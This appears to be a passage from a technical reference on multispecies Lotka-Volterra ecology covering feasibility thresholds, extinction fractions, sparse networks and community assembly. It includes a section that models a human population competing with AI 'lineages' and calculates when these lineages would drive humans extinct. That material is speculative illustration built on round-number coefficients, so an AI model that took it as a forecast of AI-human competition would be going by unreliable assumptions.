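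Some communities have no stable equilibrium with every species present, whatever the sizes of their growth rates and interactions. In *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026) fix only the signs of these quantities. They prove that if every species declines on its own and helps all the others, no feasible equilibrium is stable, however many species there are. With three species, four sign patterns rule out stable coexistence, including one in which a species competes with two mutualists that cannot live alone.

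These obstructions apply only to equations in which the effects of different species add together. Çelik and colleagues also prove that, for any growth rates and pairwise coefficients, suitable higher-order interactions can create a feasible, stable equilibrium. The time-average proof does not carry over to higher-order terms, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

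### The threshold for random interactions

Strong enough random interactions can leave some species without a positive equilibrium abundance. Suppose all carrying capacities are equal and the effects between species average zero, with standard deviation σ. To a first approximation, a species' abundance as a share of its carrying capacity is 1 minus the sum of the effects on it. Across species, this sum has standard deviation s = σ√(SC), which must be below 1 under May's stability condition.

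The species with the most unfavourable sum is the first to run out of room. Among S draws from a normal distribution, the lowest lies about √(2 log S) standard deviations below the average, where log is the natural logarithm. The rarest species therefore has an abundance of about 1 − s√(2 log S) times its carrying capacity, and all species survive if

s√(2 log S) < 1

The random effects must therefore be weaker than May's limit by a factor of √(2 log S). Akjouj and colleagues credit the proof to Bizeul and Najim (2021). As S grows, the probability that every species survives tends to 1 if s stays a fixed percentage below the threshold and to 0 if it stays a fixed percentage above it. The next table compares the two limits on σ when every species interacts with every other.

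| Species | √(2 log S) | Largest σ for stability | Largest σ for all to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.032 | 0.0085 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 0.010 | 0.0023 |

The factor grows slowly, but it greatly lowers the species limit. If σ is 0.05, May's condition allows 400 species, whereas the feasibility condition allows only about 50.

In a community of competitors whose coefficients average m, the right-hand side becomes 1 − m, as it did in the stability condition. With 100 species and m = 0.5, σ must be below about 0.016 for all of them to survive, compared with 0.05 for stability. About 95% of the coefficients would then have to lie between 0.47 and 0.53.

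The threshold is exact only in the limit of many species. With 100 species, the lowest draw is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below average, not 3.0, so about four in five communities exactly at the threshold still keep every species. The threshold also assumes that all species have the same growth rate in the scaled equations, where growth rate and carrying capacity coincide. Akjouj and colleagues report that when growth rates differ between species, feasibility is lost gradually over a range of interaction strengths.

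### How many species survive

Beyond the threshold, the question is how many species remain and how common they are. Akjouj and colleagues describe two methods from statistical physics, by Bunin (2017) and Galla (2018), that lead to the same equations. Each species experiences the sum of many small random effects, which is approximately normal. The spread of this sum depends on the abundances of the other species, and those abundances depend on the spread, so the calculation looks for a value consistent with both. The survivors' abundances then follow a normal distribution cut off at zero. Solving the equations for uncorrelated effects with an average of zero gives these results:

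| s | Share of species that survive |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 0.7 | 85% |
| 1.0 | 68% |
| 1.4 | 50% |

Akjouj and colleagues compared the equations with simulations of 1,000 species, using at least 100 random draws for each strength, and found close agreement up to s = 1. Mathematicians have proved that a large community has a single, globally stable equilibrium if s is below about 0.71. That limit is not strict, because the simulations still reached a single equilibrium in nearly all cases up to s = 1. The estimate of the surviving share rests on the physicists' calculation and the simulations.

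Jacquod found a shorter way to estimate the share of species that go extinct when that share is small. He solved the linear equations for all species at once, allowed negative abundances, and counted species below zero as extinct. The solutions follow an ordinary normal distribution. With equal carrying capacities and uncorrelated effects, its mean is √(1 − s²)/s standard deviations above zero. If s is 0.5, that is 1.73 standard deviations, so 4.2% of species fall below zero, almost the same share as in the table.

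Species with negative abundances in the linear solution can be counted as extinct here because deleting a few species out of many barely changes conditions for the rest. Jacquod shows that the survivors' abundances shift in proportion to the share of species deleted. In one simulated community, six species had negative abundances in the linear solution, and six died out when the equations were run forward in time. In a community of three, deleting one species is a large change, so the signs predict extinction much less reliably.

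The formula also implies that a species with no particular disadvantage could be fairly safe in a community that is almost certain to lose at least one species. If s is 0.3, a given species has a 0.07% chance of disappearing, but the chance that at least one species disappears is 7% in a community of 100 species, 52% in one of 1,000 and over 99.9% in one of 10,000.

This holds only if s stays the same as the community grows, which requires each interaction to weaken. If σ stays at 0.03, going from 100 to 1,000 species raises s from 0.3 to 0.95. By the equations behind the table, each species' risk rises from 0.07% to about 29%.

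A follow-up, *Fixed-Point Abundances and the Onset of Extinctions in Multispecies Lotka-Volterra Ecosystems* (Jacquod, 2026), derives formulas that allow for correlated effects and unequal carrying capacities. Negative correlation between the two effects in a pair reduces extinctions, just as it favours stability, and positive correlation increases them. At s = 0.4, about 1.1% of species die out if the effects are uncorrelated, 0.6% if the correlation is −0.5, as when predator–prey pairs predominate, and 2.0% if it is +0.5.

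When carrying capacities are equal, average competition doesn't affect the share of species that die out, because it reduces the average abundance and the spread in the same proportion. When carrying capacities differ, it increases the loss. For example, if they vary with a standard deviation of 20% and s is 0.2, the formulas give a loss of about 0.03% of species without average competition, and about 6% if the average coefficients add up to 2 over the whole community.

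Competition lowers the average abundance to a third of the carrying capacity but leaves the differences between carrying capacities unchanged. A shortfall of 20% of the carrying capacity then equals 60% of a typical species' abundance. Crowding therefore does the most harm to species with low carrying capacities. Jacquod concludes that extinctions are inevitable in a large enough community if the spread of carrying capacities does not shrink as species are added.

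### Why extinctions come before instability

Stability depends on how the whole community responds to a disturbance, while feasibility depends on the worst-placed species. Adding species at the same s leaves the community's response almost unchanged but makes the worst-placed species worse off, so the two conditions differ by a factor that grows with S.

The two limits are also linked through the inverse matrix. Marcus, Turner and Bunin (2024), in *Extinctions as a vestige of instability*, study this link for competitors that affect each other equally. With this symmetry, which the three-species example has, any feasible equilibrium is stable if all the eigenvalues of the competition matrix are positive. The next table shows how the example changes as population 2's coefficient with its two rivals rises.

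| Coefficient | N_1 and N_3 | N_2 | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 51 | 38 | 0.37 |
| 0.70 | 58 | 19 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 67 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 91 | −45 | 0.09 |
| 0.86 | 673 | −1,058 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | −83 | 250 | −0.05 |

Stability ends at a coefficient of about 0.866, where the smallest eigenvalue reaches zero. Inverting the matrix involves dividing by this eigenvalue, so the calculated abundances become very large in magnitude as it approaches zero. They cannot all be large and positive, because the populations' combined effect on each population must still equal 100, so some must cross zero and fall towards minus infinity. Population 2 crosses zero at 0.75, well before stability would be lost. In the real dynamics, its abundance falls smoothly to zero as the coefficient rises to 0.75, and its rivals stay at 67 at higher coefficients.

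Extinctions also make the remaining community more stable. A community with s = 1 would be at May's limit if all its species survived, but about a third of them cannot persist. Each survivor interacts with fewer species, so s for the survivors is about 0.82. The survivors meet May's condition until the original s reaches about 1.4, when half the species are gone. Bacterial communities in the laboratory follow the same sequence, losing species first and starting to fluctuate later.

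According to Lechon Alonso et al. (2026), an early reply to May reached the related conclusion that, among random competitive communities with a feasible equilibrium, larger ones are more likely to be stable. Feasible equilibria become rarer as communities grow, but those that exist are usually stable. Jacquod's theory is statistical, so it cannot exclude rare communities that lose stability before feasibility, but none appeared in the simulations.

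### When interactions drift

All these results assume fixed coefficients. In *Feasibility as a moving target*, Eskin, Nguyen and Vural (2026) let each coefficient fluctuate at random around a constant average, to which it tends to return. The equilibrium then moves, and the abundances follow it. A species is at risk of extinction whenever its equilibrium abundance becomes negative, even if the community is stable at every moment.

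Large shifts of the equilibrium are more common than the normally distributed fluctuations in the coefficients would suggest. The probability density of a large equilibrium abundance y falls only as 1/y², whatever the size or structure of the community, because some fluctuations bring the matrix close to having no inverse. In the example, changing one coefficient from 0.80 to 0.86 does this and multiplies some of the calculated abundances more than twentyfold. When the fluctuations are small, such cases are rare and the distribution of abundances is close to normal.

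Eskin and colleagues looked for this pattern in 34 species or groups from a lake observed for 33 years and a laboratory tank of Baltic plankton kept under constant conditions for over 2,300 days. A power law was a plausible fit for most of them, with a median exponent of 2.56 compared with the predicted 2. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a log-normal distribution also fitted all 34 and observed abundances are only a proxy for the moving equilibrium.

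A single species' risk of losing its positive equilibrium depends mainly on the ratio of its average equilibrium abundance to the standard deviation of its fluctuations. According to a formula based on this ratio, a species with a ratio of 2 loses its positive equilibrium after about nine relaxation times, where one relaxation time is how long the equilibrium takes to drift back towards its average. With a ratio of 4, the loss takes about 1,900 relaxation times. In simulations based on 98 real networks, the formula predicted these times very well for food webs and moderately well for mutualists such as plants and seed dispersers.

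Larger communities tolerate less fluctuation. In simulated random communities, the level of fluctuation that made a loss of feasibility nearly certain fell in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of species. However, Eskin and colleagues count a loss as soon as any species' equilibrium abundance becomes negative. A real population would then begin to decline, but it could recover if its equilibrium became positive again soon enough. Ferraro and colleagues found that fluctuating effects help a community settle on one trajectory, which is consistent with these results because that trajectory can still take a species close to zero.

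### When most species do not interact

If each species interacts with only d others, the condition becomes σ√d√(2 log S) < 1. Akjouj and colleagues report a proof for certain networks in which d grows with the size of the community. With 1,000 species and ten links each, σ can be up to about 0.085, ten times the limit when all species interact. The logarithm still contains the total number of species because any of the 1,000 could have an unfavourable set of links.

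When each species interacts with very few others, the sum of their effects on it is no longer close to normally distributed. In Jacquod's simulations of 607 species, the formulas remained accurate when 5% of links existed, or about 30 per species, and began to deviate at 1%, or about six. Tarabolo, Dall'Asta and Mulet found nearly normal abundance distributions with ten links per species but strongly skewed ones with three (*Sparse Interactions Reshape Stability in Random Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, 2025).

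Sparse networks can also destabilize a community without any random variation in the coefficients. Suppose every species has d competitors and all coefficients are the same. Tarabolo and colleagues confirm that the equal-abundance equilibrium becomes unstable when the coefficient exceeds 1/(2√(d − 1)), which is 0.17 for ten competitors and 0.35 for three. If all species competed with one another, the equilibrium would remain stable up to a coefficient of 1.

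The difference arises because a species usually doesn't compete with its competitors' other competitors. If species A becomes more abundant, it suppresses its competitor B, which helps B's other competitors, and these may not compete with A at all. Common and rare species can then alternate through the network, and several such arrangements can be stable. Just beyond the limit, species' final abundances depend on their initial ones. With much stronger competition, many more species die out, and which ones survive depends on the initial abundances as well as the coefficients.

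## One population facing many rivals: a worked calculation

The feasibility results describe how many species a large community keeps. For people among AI lineages, the question is narrower: whether one particular population survives. We can answer it exactly with a small version of the equations. The calculations in this section are this reference's own illustrations unless the text credits a source. The coefficients are round numbers, not estimates.

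### Humans among identical lineages

Suppose that S AI lineages, all alike, live alongside a human population of abundance H. Each lineage has carrying capacity K, and the human population has carrying capacity K_H. One unit of a lineage has an effect a on every other lineage and an effect b on humans. One unit of humans has an effect c on each lineage. The equations are then:

dH/dt = r_H H (1 − (H + b Σ_j N_j)/K_H)

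dN_i/dt = r N_i (1 − (N_i + a Σ_{j≠i} N_j + cH)/K)

The term b Σ_j N_j is the competitive load on humans.

To find out whether humans could recover from a very low level, set H close to zero and let the lineages settle. Each lineage stops growing when N + (S − 1)aN = K, so its abundance is K/(1 + (S − 1)a). The total abundance of all lineages is

T = SK / (1 + (S − 1)a)

The few remaining humans then grow at a per-head rate of r_H(1 − bT/K_H), which is positive only if

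K_H > bT

The lineages can enter a world full of people if cK_H is below K. If both conditions hold, humans and lineages coexist, and the human abundance is

H = (K_H − bT) / (1 − bcT/K)

The coefficient c therefore affects how many people there are at equilibrium, but not whether they can recover from rarity.

The next table uses K = K_H = 100, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1. It shows the lineage abundances and the load that a few surviving humans would face.

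| Lineages | Abundance of each | Total T | Load if b = 0.6 | Humans if b = 0.6 | Humans if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 42.6 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 133 | 80 | 21.7 | 49.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 90 | 11.0 | 42.6 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 96 | 4.4 | 38.5 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 167 | 100 | 0 | 35.7 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 182 | 109 | 0 | 29.4 |

Because the lineages also compete with one another, a second lineage reduces the first from 100 to 67, but it adds 67 of its own, so the total rises by a third. Each further lineage raises the total by less than the one before. The fifth raises it by only about 7, but at b = 0.6 the first four have already reduced humans to so few that this small increase eliminates them.

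At the threshold of exactly five lineages, a human population shrinks towards zero ever more slowly. With six or more, the decline becomes exponential, though it can still be slow. If r_H is 2% a year, ten lineages would reduce a small human population by about 0.18% a year, halving it in about 380 years.

Under the equations, a population of 4.4 is safe. *Biodiversity in model ecosystems, I* (Bastolla, Lässig and colleagues, 2005) adds the condition that a species dies out below a critical density, partly to allow for chance. If the critical level for humans were 5, four lineages would be enough to eliminate them.

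Treating lineages as identical is a simplification. Stone (2016), in *The Google matrix controls the stability of structured ecological and biological networks*, calls a community in which all species compete equally the "uniform competition model" and adds random variation to make it more realistic. Enough variation would eliminate some lineages, as in the previous section, and S would then have to be the number of survivors.

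### How crowding among the lineages limits the load

The load depends strongly on a, the competition between lineages. The next table gives the load on humans when b is 0.6 and K is 100. Humans can recover only where the load is below 100.

| a | 1 lineage | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 120 | 300 | 600 | 6,000 | none |
| 0.25 | 60 | 96 | 150 | 185 | 233 | 240 |
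| 0.5 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 109 | 119 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 69 | 75 | 77 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If a is 1, as it would be for lineages that competed only for computing power, the total stays at 100 however many lineages share it, so a hundred lineages put no more load on humans than one does. If a is 0, the lineages do not limit one another. Each reaches 100 and adds 60 to the load, so two lineages are enough to eliminate humans, although humans could coexist with either one alone.

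For values in between, T approaches K/a as the number of lineages grows, so the load approaches bK/a. Humans can survive any number of lineages if this does not exceed K_H, or in other words if

b/a ≤ K_H/K

When b/a equals K_H/K, the human population survives any finite number of lineages but dwindles towards zero as the number grows. When b/a is strictly lower, humans keep a lasting share however many lineages there are. With equal carrying capacities, humans therefore pass the test if a unit of an AI lineage harms them less than it harms another lineage. At b = 0.6 and a = 0.5 the ratio is 1.2, and humans die out once there are enough lineages. At b = 0.4 it is 0.8, and they never fall below about 21.7. As with the load, the choice of reference model does not affect the test, because it changes b/a and K_H/K in the same proportion.

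If the test fails, humans disappear once the number of lineages reaches

S = K_H(1 − a) / (bK − aK_H)

With b = 0.6 and equal carrying capacities of 100, the threshold number of rivals is 3 for a = 0.4, 5 for a = 0.5, 9 for a = 0.55 and 41 for a = 0.59. When a is close to b, a small error in a changes the threshold several-fold, so forecasting how many lineages people could withstand would require very accurate coefficients.

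Ecologists already measure a quantity close to T. *Quantitative predictions from competition theory with incomplete information on model parameters* (2017) uses the relative yield total, which divides each species' abundance in the mixture by its abundance alone and adds up the results. A total above 1 means that the species use resources in complementary ways. For the identical lineages, the total is T/K, so two lineages with a total of 1.33 must have a = 0.5. Ecologists could therefore find a by observing the lineages together and apart, but finding b would also require observing people.

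### Diffuse competition

Ecologists call the combined pressure of many competitors diffuse competition. *An Experimental Study of Diffuse Competition in Harvester Ants* (Davidson, 1985) takes its definition, "competition by a constellation of species", from Robert MacArthur's 1972 book *Geographical Ecology*. MacArthur added up the effects of the competitors and concluded that having more coexisting species always puts each one at a disadvantage, unless their niches, the ranges of resources they use, also come to overlap less. The identical lineages behave this way whenever a is below 1. Some ecologists now use the term for the special case in which all coefficients between different species are equal, as *Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms* (2022) does.

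MacArthur's exception corresponds to a fall in b as lineages arrive. For the load to stay at 60 when a is 0.5, b would have to fall from 0.6 with one lineage to 0.36 with five, and to 0.30 with a very large number. The abstract of Eric Pianka's 1974 paper *Niche Overlap and Diffuse Competition* reports a similar pattern in nature, in which the average overlap between pairs of species decreases as diffuse competition becomes more intense. Pianka thought that how much overlap species can tolerate probably depends more on the number of potential competitors than on how variable the environment is. The pattern he found was a correlation, so it could not establish that competition had caused the smaller overlap.

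As in the random communities of the previous section, crowding makes small differences in carrying capacity matter more. Suppose that a and b are both 0.5, so that each lineage competes with humans only as strongly as with the other lineages, but K_H is 90 instead of 100. The load is then 100S/(S + 1), which is only 50 with one lineage but reaches 90 with nine, enough to exclude humans because of their 10% disadvantage.

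Bastolla and colleagues derived a general version of this result. If S species all compete with the same coefficient ρ, a species can persist only if its growth capacity is no more than a fraction 1/(1 + Sρ/(1 − ρ)) below the average. With ten species and ρ = 0.5, the permitted shortfall is 1/11, or 9.1%. This matches the example, where nine lineages at 100 and humans at 90 have an average of 99, and 90 is 9.1% below it. With 100 species, the permitted shortfall is about 1%. Bastolla and colleagues obtained equivalent conditions whether species competed directly or by consuming a shared resource.

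They also use the term "competition load", but they mean a list of weights, one for each species, given by the principal eigenvector of the competition matrix. Roughly, a species with a higher weight bears more of the community's competition. Many species can coexist only if their growth capacities are nearly proportional to these weights.

### Unequal lineages

Real lineages would differ in both abundance and harmfulness. If b_j is the effect of lineage j on humans, the load becomes Σ b_j N_j, which can be rewritten as

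load = S × (average b × average N + covariance of b and N)

The covariance is positive if the lineages that harm humans most are also the most abundant, and negative if they are the rarest.

Suppose two lineages with a = 0.5 have carrying capacities of 120 and 80. While humans are rare, the lineages settle at about 107 and 27, for a total of 133, the same as for two lineages with carrying capacities of 100. Suppose also that one lineage has an effect of 0.8 on humans and the other 0.4, so the average is still 0.6.

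| Arrangement | Load on humans | Human abundance |
|---|---|---|
| The more abundant lineage is the more harmful | 96 | 4.3 |
| Both lineages are equally abundant | 80 | 21.7 |
| The less abundant lineage is the more harmful | 64 | 39.1 |

Every row has the same number of lineages, total abundance and average harmfulness, yet the human population varies ninefold. An estimate based on averages alone could therefore be badly wrong. The most realistic row depends on how lineages become abundant. Lineages that spread by serving people well might be the least harmful, whereas those that spread by taking land or energy from people would be among the most harmful. A lineage could also do both, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

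Some lineages might have no effect on humans. Suppose ten lineages have b = 0.6 and another ninety have b = 0, with a = 0.5 and K = 100 throughout. Each lineage settles at about 2, and the load on humans is about 12. Without the ninety harmless lineages, the other ten would settle at about 18 each, and humans could not survive the resulting load of 109. Competition from the harmless lineages keeps the harmful ones scarce enough for humans to survive.

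Limiting which species compete can also allow many to coexist. *Stable coexistence in indefinitely large systems of competing species* (2024) analyses networks in which each species competes with at most a fixed number of others. Stable coexistence then remains possible within a range of growth rates and competition strengths as the number of species, S, grows indefinitely. Earlier work had found that such a range shrinks in proportion to 1/√S.

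### A second rival that protects humans

One additional lineage can save humans. Suppose all carrying capacities are 100 and lineage A has an effect of 1.1 on humans. If A is the only lineage, it reaches 100, the load on humans is 110, and they die out. Now add lineage B, which has an effect of 0.2 on humans. A and B have an effect of 0.8 on each other, and humans have an effect of 0.1 on each of them.

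| Lineages present | A | B | Load while humans are rare | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 100 | – | 110 | 0 |
| B only | – | 91.8 | 20 | 81.6 |
| A and B | 53.9 | 53.9 | 72 | 29.9 |

Each unit of B adds 0.2 to the load directly, but it also displaces 0.8 units of A, each of which contributed 1.1, so it removes 0.88. The net change is a reduction of 0.68 per unit of B. While humans are rare, B settles at about 56 units, which lowers the load from 110 to 72.

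In general, B reduces the load that A alone would produce if

b_B < a_AB × b_A

Here b_A and b_B are the two lineages' effects on humans, and a_AB is B's effect on A. An identical second lineage never meets this condition when a is below 1, because b is then not smaller than ab. This is why adding lineages could only do harm in the first table.

Humans survive only if the load falls below K_H, so a lower load may not be enough. With a coefficient of 0.8 between A and B, humans are not rescued if B's effect on them is 0.7 or more. If B's effect on humans stays at 0.2, the coefficient between A and B must be above 0.3. Two lineages that served separate markets and hardly competed would each approach 100, and their combined load on humans would be close to 130.

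The protection is also sensitive to the carrying capacities. If A's capacity rises from 100 to 110, the human population falls from 30 to about 2, and at 111 it disappears. If B's capacity rises to 110 instead, the human population grows to about 50. People would therefore have a strong interest in which lineage gained even a small advantage. They would also need B to survive, because if it died out, A would return to 100 and humans would decline again.

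### Rivals' rivals in ecology

Ecologists have studied this kind of help since the 1970s. Davidson credits S. Levine's 1976 paper with the idea that a species' net effect on another is the sum of its direct effect and its indirect effects through third species. The University of Texas page *Indirect Interactions Between Species* describes a species "sandwiched" between two competitors. The two outer species are indirect mutualists because each suppresses the other's competitor. According to the page, the number of indirect paths rises exponentially with the number of species.

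Davidson tested the idea on three species of seed-eating ants in the Chihuahuan Desert in Arizona. Their workers are about 9, 7 and 2 mm long. Species next to each other in size compete strongly, but the largest and smallest eat few of the same seeds. Davidson had predicted from earlier estimates of these interactions that the largest species would help the smallest by suppressing the middle one.

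In July 1978 Davidson used insecticide to remove two of four colonies of the largest species, chosen at random, and then counted the other ants' colonies within 12 metres every summer. Relative to the controls, the middle species increased near the removed colonies between 1978 and 1980. The smallest species then declined, mainly after 1980. One would expect this delay if the effect passed through the middle species. However, the experiment had only two removal plots and two controls. It also took five years to show the effect, which a typical field study of two or three years might have missed.

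Such help may be common in theory. Stone and Roberts calculated in 1991 that, in a model community of competitors, generally 20–40% of the net effects between species are beneficial once all indirect paths are included. They found these net effects by inverting the competition matrix. In the example with A and B, the inverse matrix's entry for B's effect on humans is about +2, so each unit added to B's carrying capacity raises the human population by about two. Stone and Roberts called a community "hypercompetitive" if every species suffers from every other, and argued that this requires nearly constant conditions and very similar species. The identical lineages form such a community, so the first table is a pessimistic special case.

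Field evidence that competitors help one another indirectly is mixed. In the experiment reported in *Diversity increases indirect interactions, attenuates the intensity of competition, and promotes coexistence*, native perennial plants competed far less strongly in mixtures of many species than in pairs, and indirect interactions appeared to be part of the reason. But the modelling study *Do indirect interactions always contribute to net indirect facilitation?* (2013) found that three competitors also have two negative indirect interactions, which can outweigh the positive one. This may help to explain why ecologists rarely observe such help among plants. Microbiologists have also seen one rival protect a species from another in the laboratory, for example when *E. coli* kept a stronger competitor from displacing yeast (*Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, 2025).

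### When recovery from rarity is the wrong test

The condition K_H > bT assumes that the lineages coexist when humans are rare. Saavedra, Rohr and colleagues (2017) point out in *A structural approach for understanding multispecies coexistence* that this kind of test works only if the remaining species can persist without the rare one. Their example is rock-paper-scissors competition, in which all three species can coexist but no two can. Reducing one species to a low level then eliminates another, leaving no settled community to test against.

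A similar problem arises if A and B suppress each other with a coefficient above 1, so that only the one with the head start persists. Humans die out if A persists and settle at about 82 if B does, so their survival no longer depends on the coefficients alone.

The head start can also matter between people and the lineages. If c is above 1 and the carrying capacities are equal, an established human population keeps out any number of newly arrived lineages, even if it could not recover from low numbers once they were established. In the numerical examples c is 0.1, so the lineages can always enter, even when the human population is large.

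Finally, the calculation assumes that the lineages would prosper without people. If they depended on people for power and repairs, T would shrink as the human population did. If no lineage could survive alone, the load would disappear once humans became rare enough, and the human population would recover however large b is. The equations would then resemble a predator–prey model, in which both populations can persist but the prey may first fall to very low numbers.

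## Computer simulations of communities assembled by invasion

The examples in the previous section began with a chosen set of lineages. Real communities build up as species arrive from elsewhere and fail, join the residents or displace some of them. Ecologists call this process assembly, and the set of species that could arrive is the species pool. Each extinction deletes a row and a column from the competition matrix, and the survivors' matrix is not a random sample of the original. Simulations show how the two matrices differ and how hard it is for a rare population to enter or re-enter the finished community.

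### The procedure

Most assembly simulations follow roughly the same steps:

1. Draw carrying capacities and competition coefficients for a pool of species, usually at random.
2. Pick an absent species and calculate its invasion growth rate against the current residents.
3. If the rate is positive, add a few individuals and run the equations until the abundances settle.
4. Remove every species whose abundance has fallen below a set level.
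5. Repeat until no species in the pool can enter.

A newly arriving population can join the residents, replace one of them, or drive several extinct, as *Ecological rules for the assembly of microbiome communities* describes. The three competitors from the feasibility section each have a carrying capacity of 100. The competition coefficient is 0.5 between populations 1 and 3, and 0.8 between population 2 and each of the others. If population 2 arrives first, it reaches 100. Population 1 can still enter, and the two settle at 56 each. Their combined competitive effect on population 3 is 72, which is below its carrying capacity, so it can enter too. Population 2 then dies out even though it arrived first, leaving populations 1 and 3 at 67 each.

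### How survivors differ from the pool

Miller, terHorst and Burns (2009) measured the effect of this pruning in *The Ghost of Competition Present*. They gave ten species equal growth rates and carrying capacities and drew each competition coefficient between 0.5 and 1.5, with an average of 1. In each generation, each species had a 5% chance of arriving with five individuals, and species that died out could arrive again. Most communities settled at two to four species within 50 to 150 generations. Ten species can form 375 combinations of that size. Typically 50 to 90 of these were stable, but assembly usually led to only one. The table gives the average coefficients over 200 assembled communities.

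| Effect | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| Survivors on one another | 0.79 |
| Survivors on excluded species | 1.07 |
| Excluded species on survivors | 0.98 |
| Excluded species on one another | about 1 |

Weaker competition among the survivors makes them harder to invade because it raises their total abundance. By the formula for identical lineages, three survivors with a coefficient of 0.79 each settle at 39% of their carrying capacity, for a total of 116%, compared with 100% if the coefficient were 1. A newcomer with coefficients drawn at random from the same range could invade the unpruned community about half the time and the pruned one about a fifth of the time.

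Species that never establish themselves can also affect the final community. Miller and colleagues assembled another 100 communities, then repeated the assembly with each unsuccessful species removed from the pool in turn. In 49% of the communities, removing at least one of these species led to a different final community. They called such species "ghosts". On average, a ghost competed weakly (0.88) with the species that persisted in its presence and strongly (1.15) with the species that replaced them in its absence. A species could therefore persist because a ghost, though rarely present, suppresses its competitors. Some of the changes may have come from a different order of arrivals, since one pool can lead to more than one final community, but this would not explain why ghosts competed more strongly with one group than the other.

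### Resistance to newcomers

In *Community assembly and food web stability*, Post and Pimm (1983) simulated the growth of food webs as predators colonized them and died out. As a web developed, it became better at keeping out newcomers, and its list of species changed less easily. Its resistance to large waves of extinction stayed constant, but its local stability declined, so its populations recovered less well from disturbances.

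According to Miller and colleagues, the ecologist Ted Case (1990) built stable Lotka–Volterra communities of competitors with random coefficients, either by discarding unstable combinations or by adjusting the carrying capacities. He then introduced invaders with traits from the same distribution. Invaders were less likely to succeed when there were more residents or when competition was stronger on average.

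A simplified calculation also shows that invasion becomes less likely as residents become more numerous or compete more strongly. Suppose that S identical residents affect each other with a coefficient m, and that a newcomer has the same carrying capacity and random coefficients with mean m and standard deviation σ. The newcomer's chance of entering is the probability that a standard normal variable is below (1 − m)/(σ√S), the ratio of the two quantities in the stability condition for competitors. If m is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the chance is 99% with one resident, 79% with ten and 60% with a hundred. With ten residents, raising m to 0.8 lowers it to 62%. Pruning lowers these chances further.

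Adding resident species can make a community easier to invade. In simulations of microbes that interact through chemicals, *Revisiting the invasion paradox* reports that resistance to invasion was often strongest at an intermediate number of resident species. In Lotka–Volterra simulations, *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* found that richer communities were easier to invade because they tended to fluctuate, and more invaders established in fluctuating communities than in stable ones.

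A test that requires a stable equilibrium would reject communities that persist by cycling. Law and Morton (1996), in *Permanence and the Assembly of Ecological Communities*, instead used a criterion called permanence. A community is permanent if, from any starting point with every species present, all abundances eventually stay between a fixed positive minimum and a fixed maximum. Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022), in *Permanence via invasion graphs*, later proved conditions under which the signs of the invasion growth rates are enough to establish permanence. Miller and colleagues report that resistance to invasion in Law and Morton's simulations first fell, then stayed fairly constant while species replaced one another for a long time, and finally rose quickly as the last community formed. A population that became rare early would therefore have had a better chance of returning than one that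 became rare at the end.

### When the order of arrival matters

Serván and Allesina, in *Tractable models of ecological assembly* (2021), represent assembly as a graph in which each node is a community and each arrow is an invasion. They assume that new species arrive rarely and in small numbers, and that species affect each other symmetrically once their abundances are suitably scaled. Every successful invasion then raises a certain quantity, so the community can never return to an earlier state. This quantity is the total abundance when carrying capacities are equal and the coefficients are symmetric, and in the example above it rises from 100 to 111 to 133.

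If all the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix are also positive, the order of arrival does not affect the final community, which is the same as if all species had started together. Otherwise there can be several final communities (one pool of five species had three), and the order of arrival can determine which one forms. *Species assembly in model ecosystems, I* (2010) traced every assembly path in a different, simplified model and found a single end state, which was either one community that nothing could invade or a closed set of communities that replaced one another.

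Without symmetry, some communities can persist once they exist but cannot form again from their own members alone. Pimm, and Law and Morton, called them "Humpty Dumpty" communities. Rebuilding one requires other species that take part for a while and then disappear. If people belonged to such a community, protecting every current member would matter more, because reintroducing a lost species might not restore the rest.

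These results also assume that a community settles before the next species arrives. If species arrive at random at an average rate u, the chance that none arrives during a time t is e^(−ut). With one new AI lineage a year on average and a human population that took 50 years to settle, the chance of it settling undisturbed would be practically zero, so starting with many rivals at once would be the better approximation.

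The timing of invasions can determine whether three species with rock-paper-scissors competition coexist. If they arrive far apart in time, each newcomer eliminates the resident, leaving one species at a time. If the third arrives while the second is still displacing the first, all three may persist.

### Large arrivals

Few simulations vary how many individuals arrive at once. Kurkjian, Akbari and Momeni (2021), in *The impact of interactions on invasion and colonization resistance in microbial communities*, did so for simulated microbes that help or inhibit each other through the chemicals they release and consume. For each community, they let 20 species interact through 10 chemicals for 200 generations and kept the species that coexisted. They then added one new species and ran the model for another 200 generations. The newcomer grew on average 50% faster than the residents when alone,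 but most of the residents' chemicals that affected it were harmful. There were four possible outcomes:

| | All residents persist | Some residents die out |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer persists** | Augmentation | Displacement |
| **Newcomer dies out** | Resistance | Disruption |

The size of the arriving population made little difference until it reached about 10% of the resident population. Above that, resistance became less common, while displacement and disruption became more common. Augmentation became no more likely. When Kurkjian and colleagues added competition for a single limiting resource, larger arriving populations mainly increased disruption. The "number of invaders" in their summary means the number of cells of one invading species, so the study does not show what happens when several new species arrive together.

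In a disrupted community, a competitor drives residents extinct and then dies out itself. A competitor that arrives in large numbers probably changes the chemical environment for long enough to push some residents below the extinction level. Something similar could happen with AI, since a developer can put a new lineage on a great many chips within weeks. A lineage that failed commercially might still do lasting damage.

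In the model, communities whose members mostly helped one another resisted invasion better. When the newcomer produced no chemicals that could help the residents, augmentation disappeared and displacement became more common.

### Cycles and persistent fluctuations

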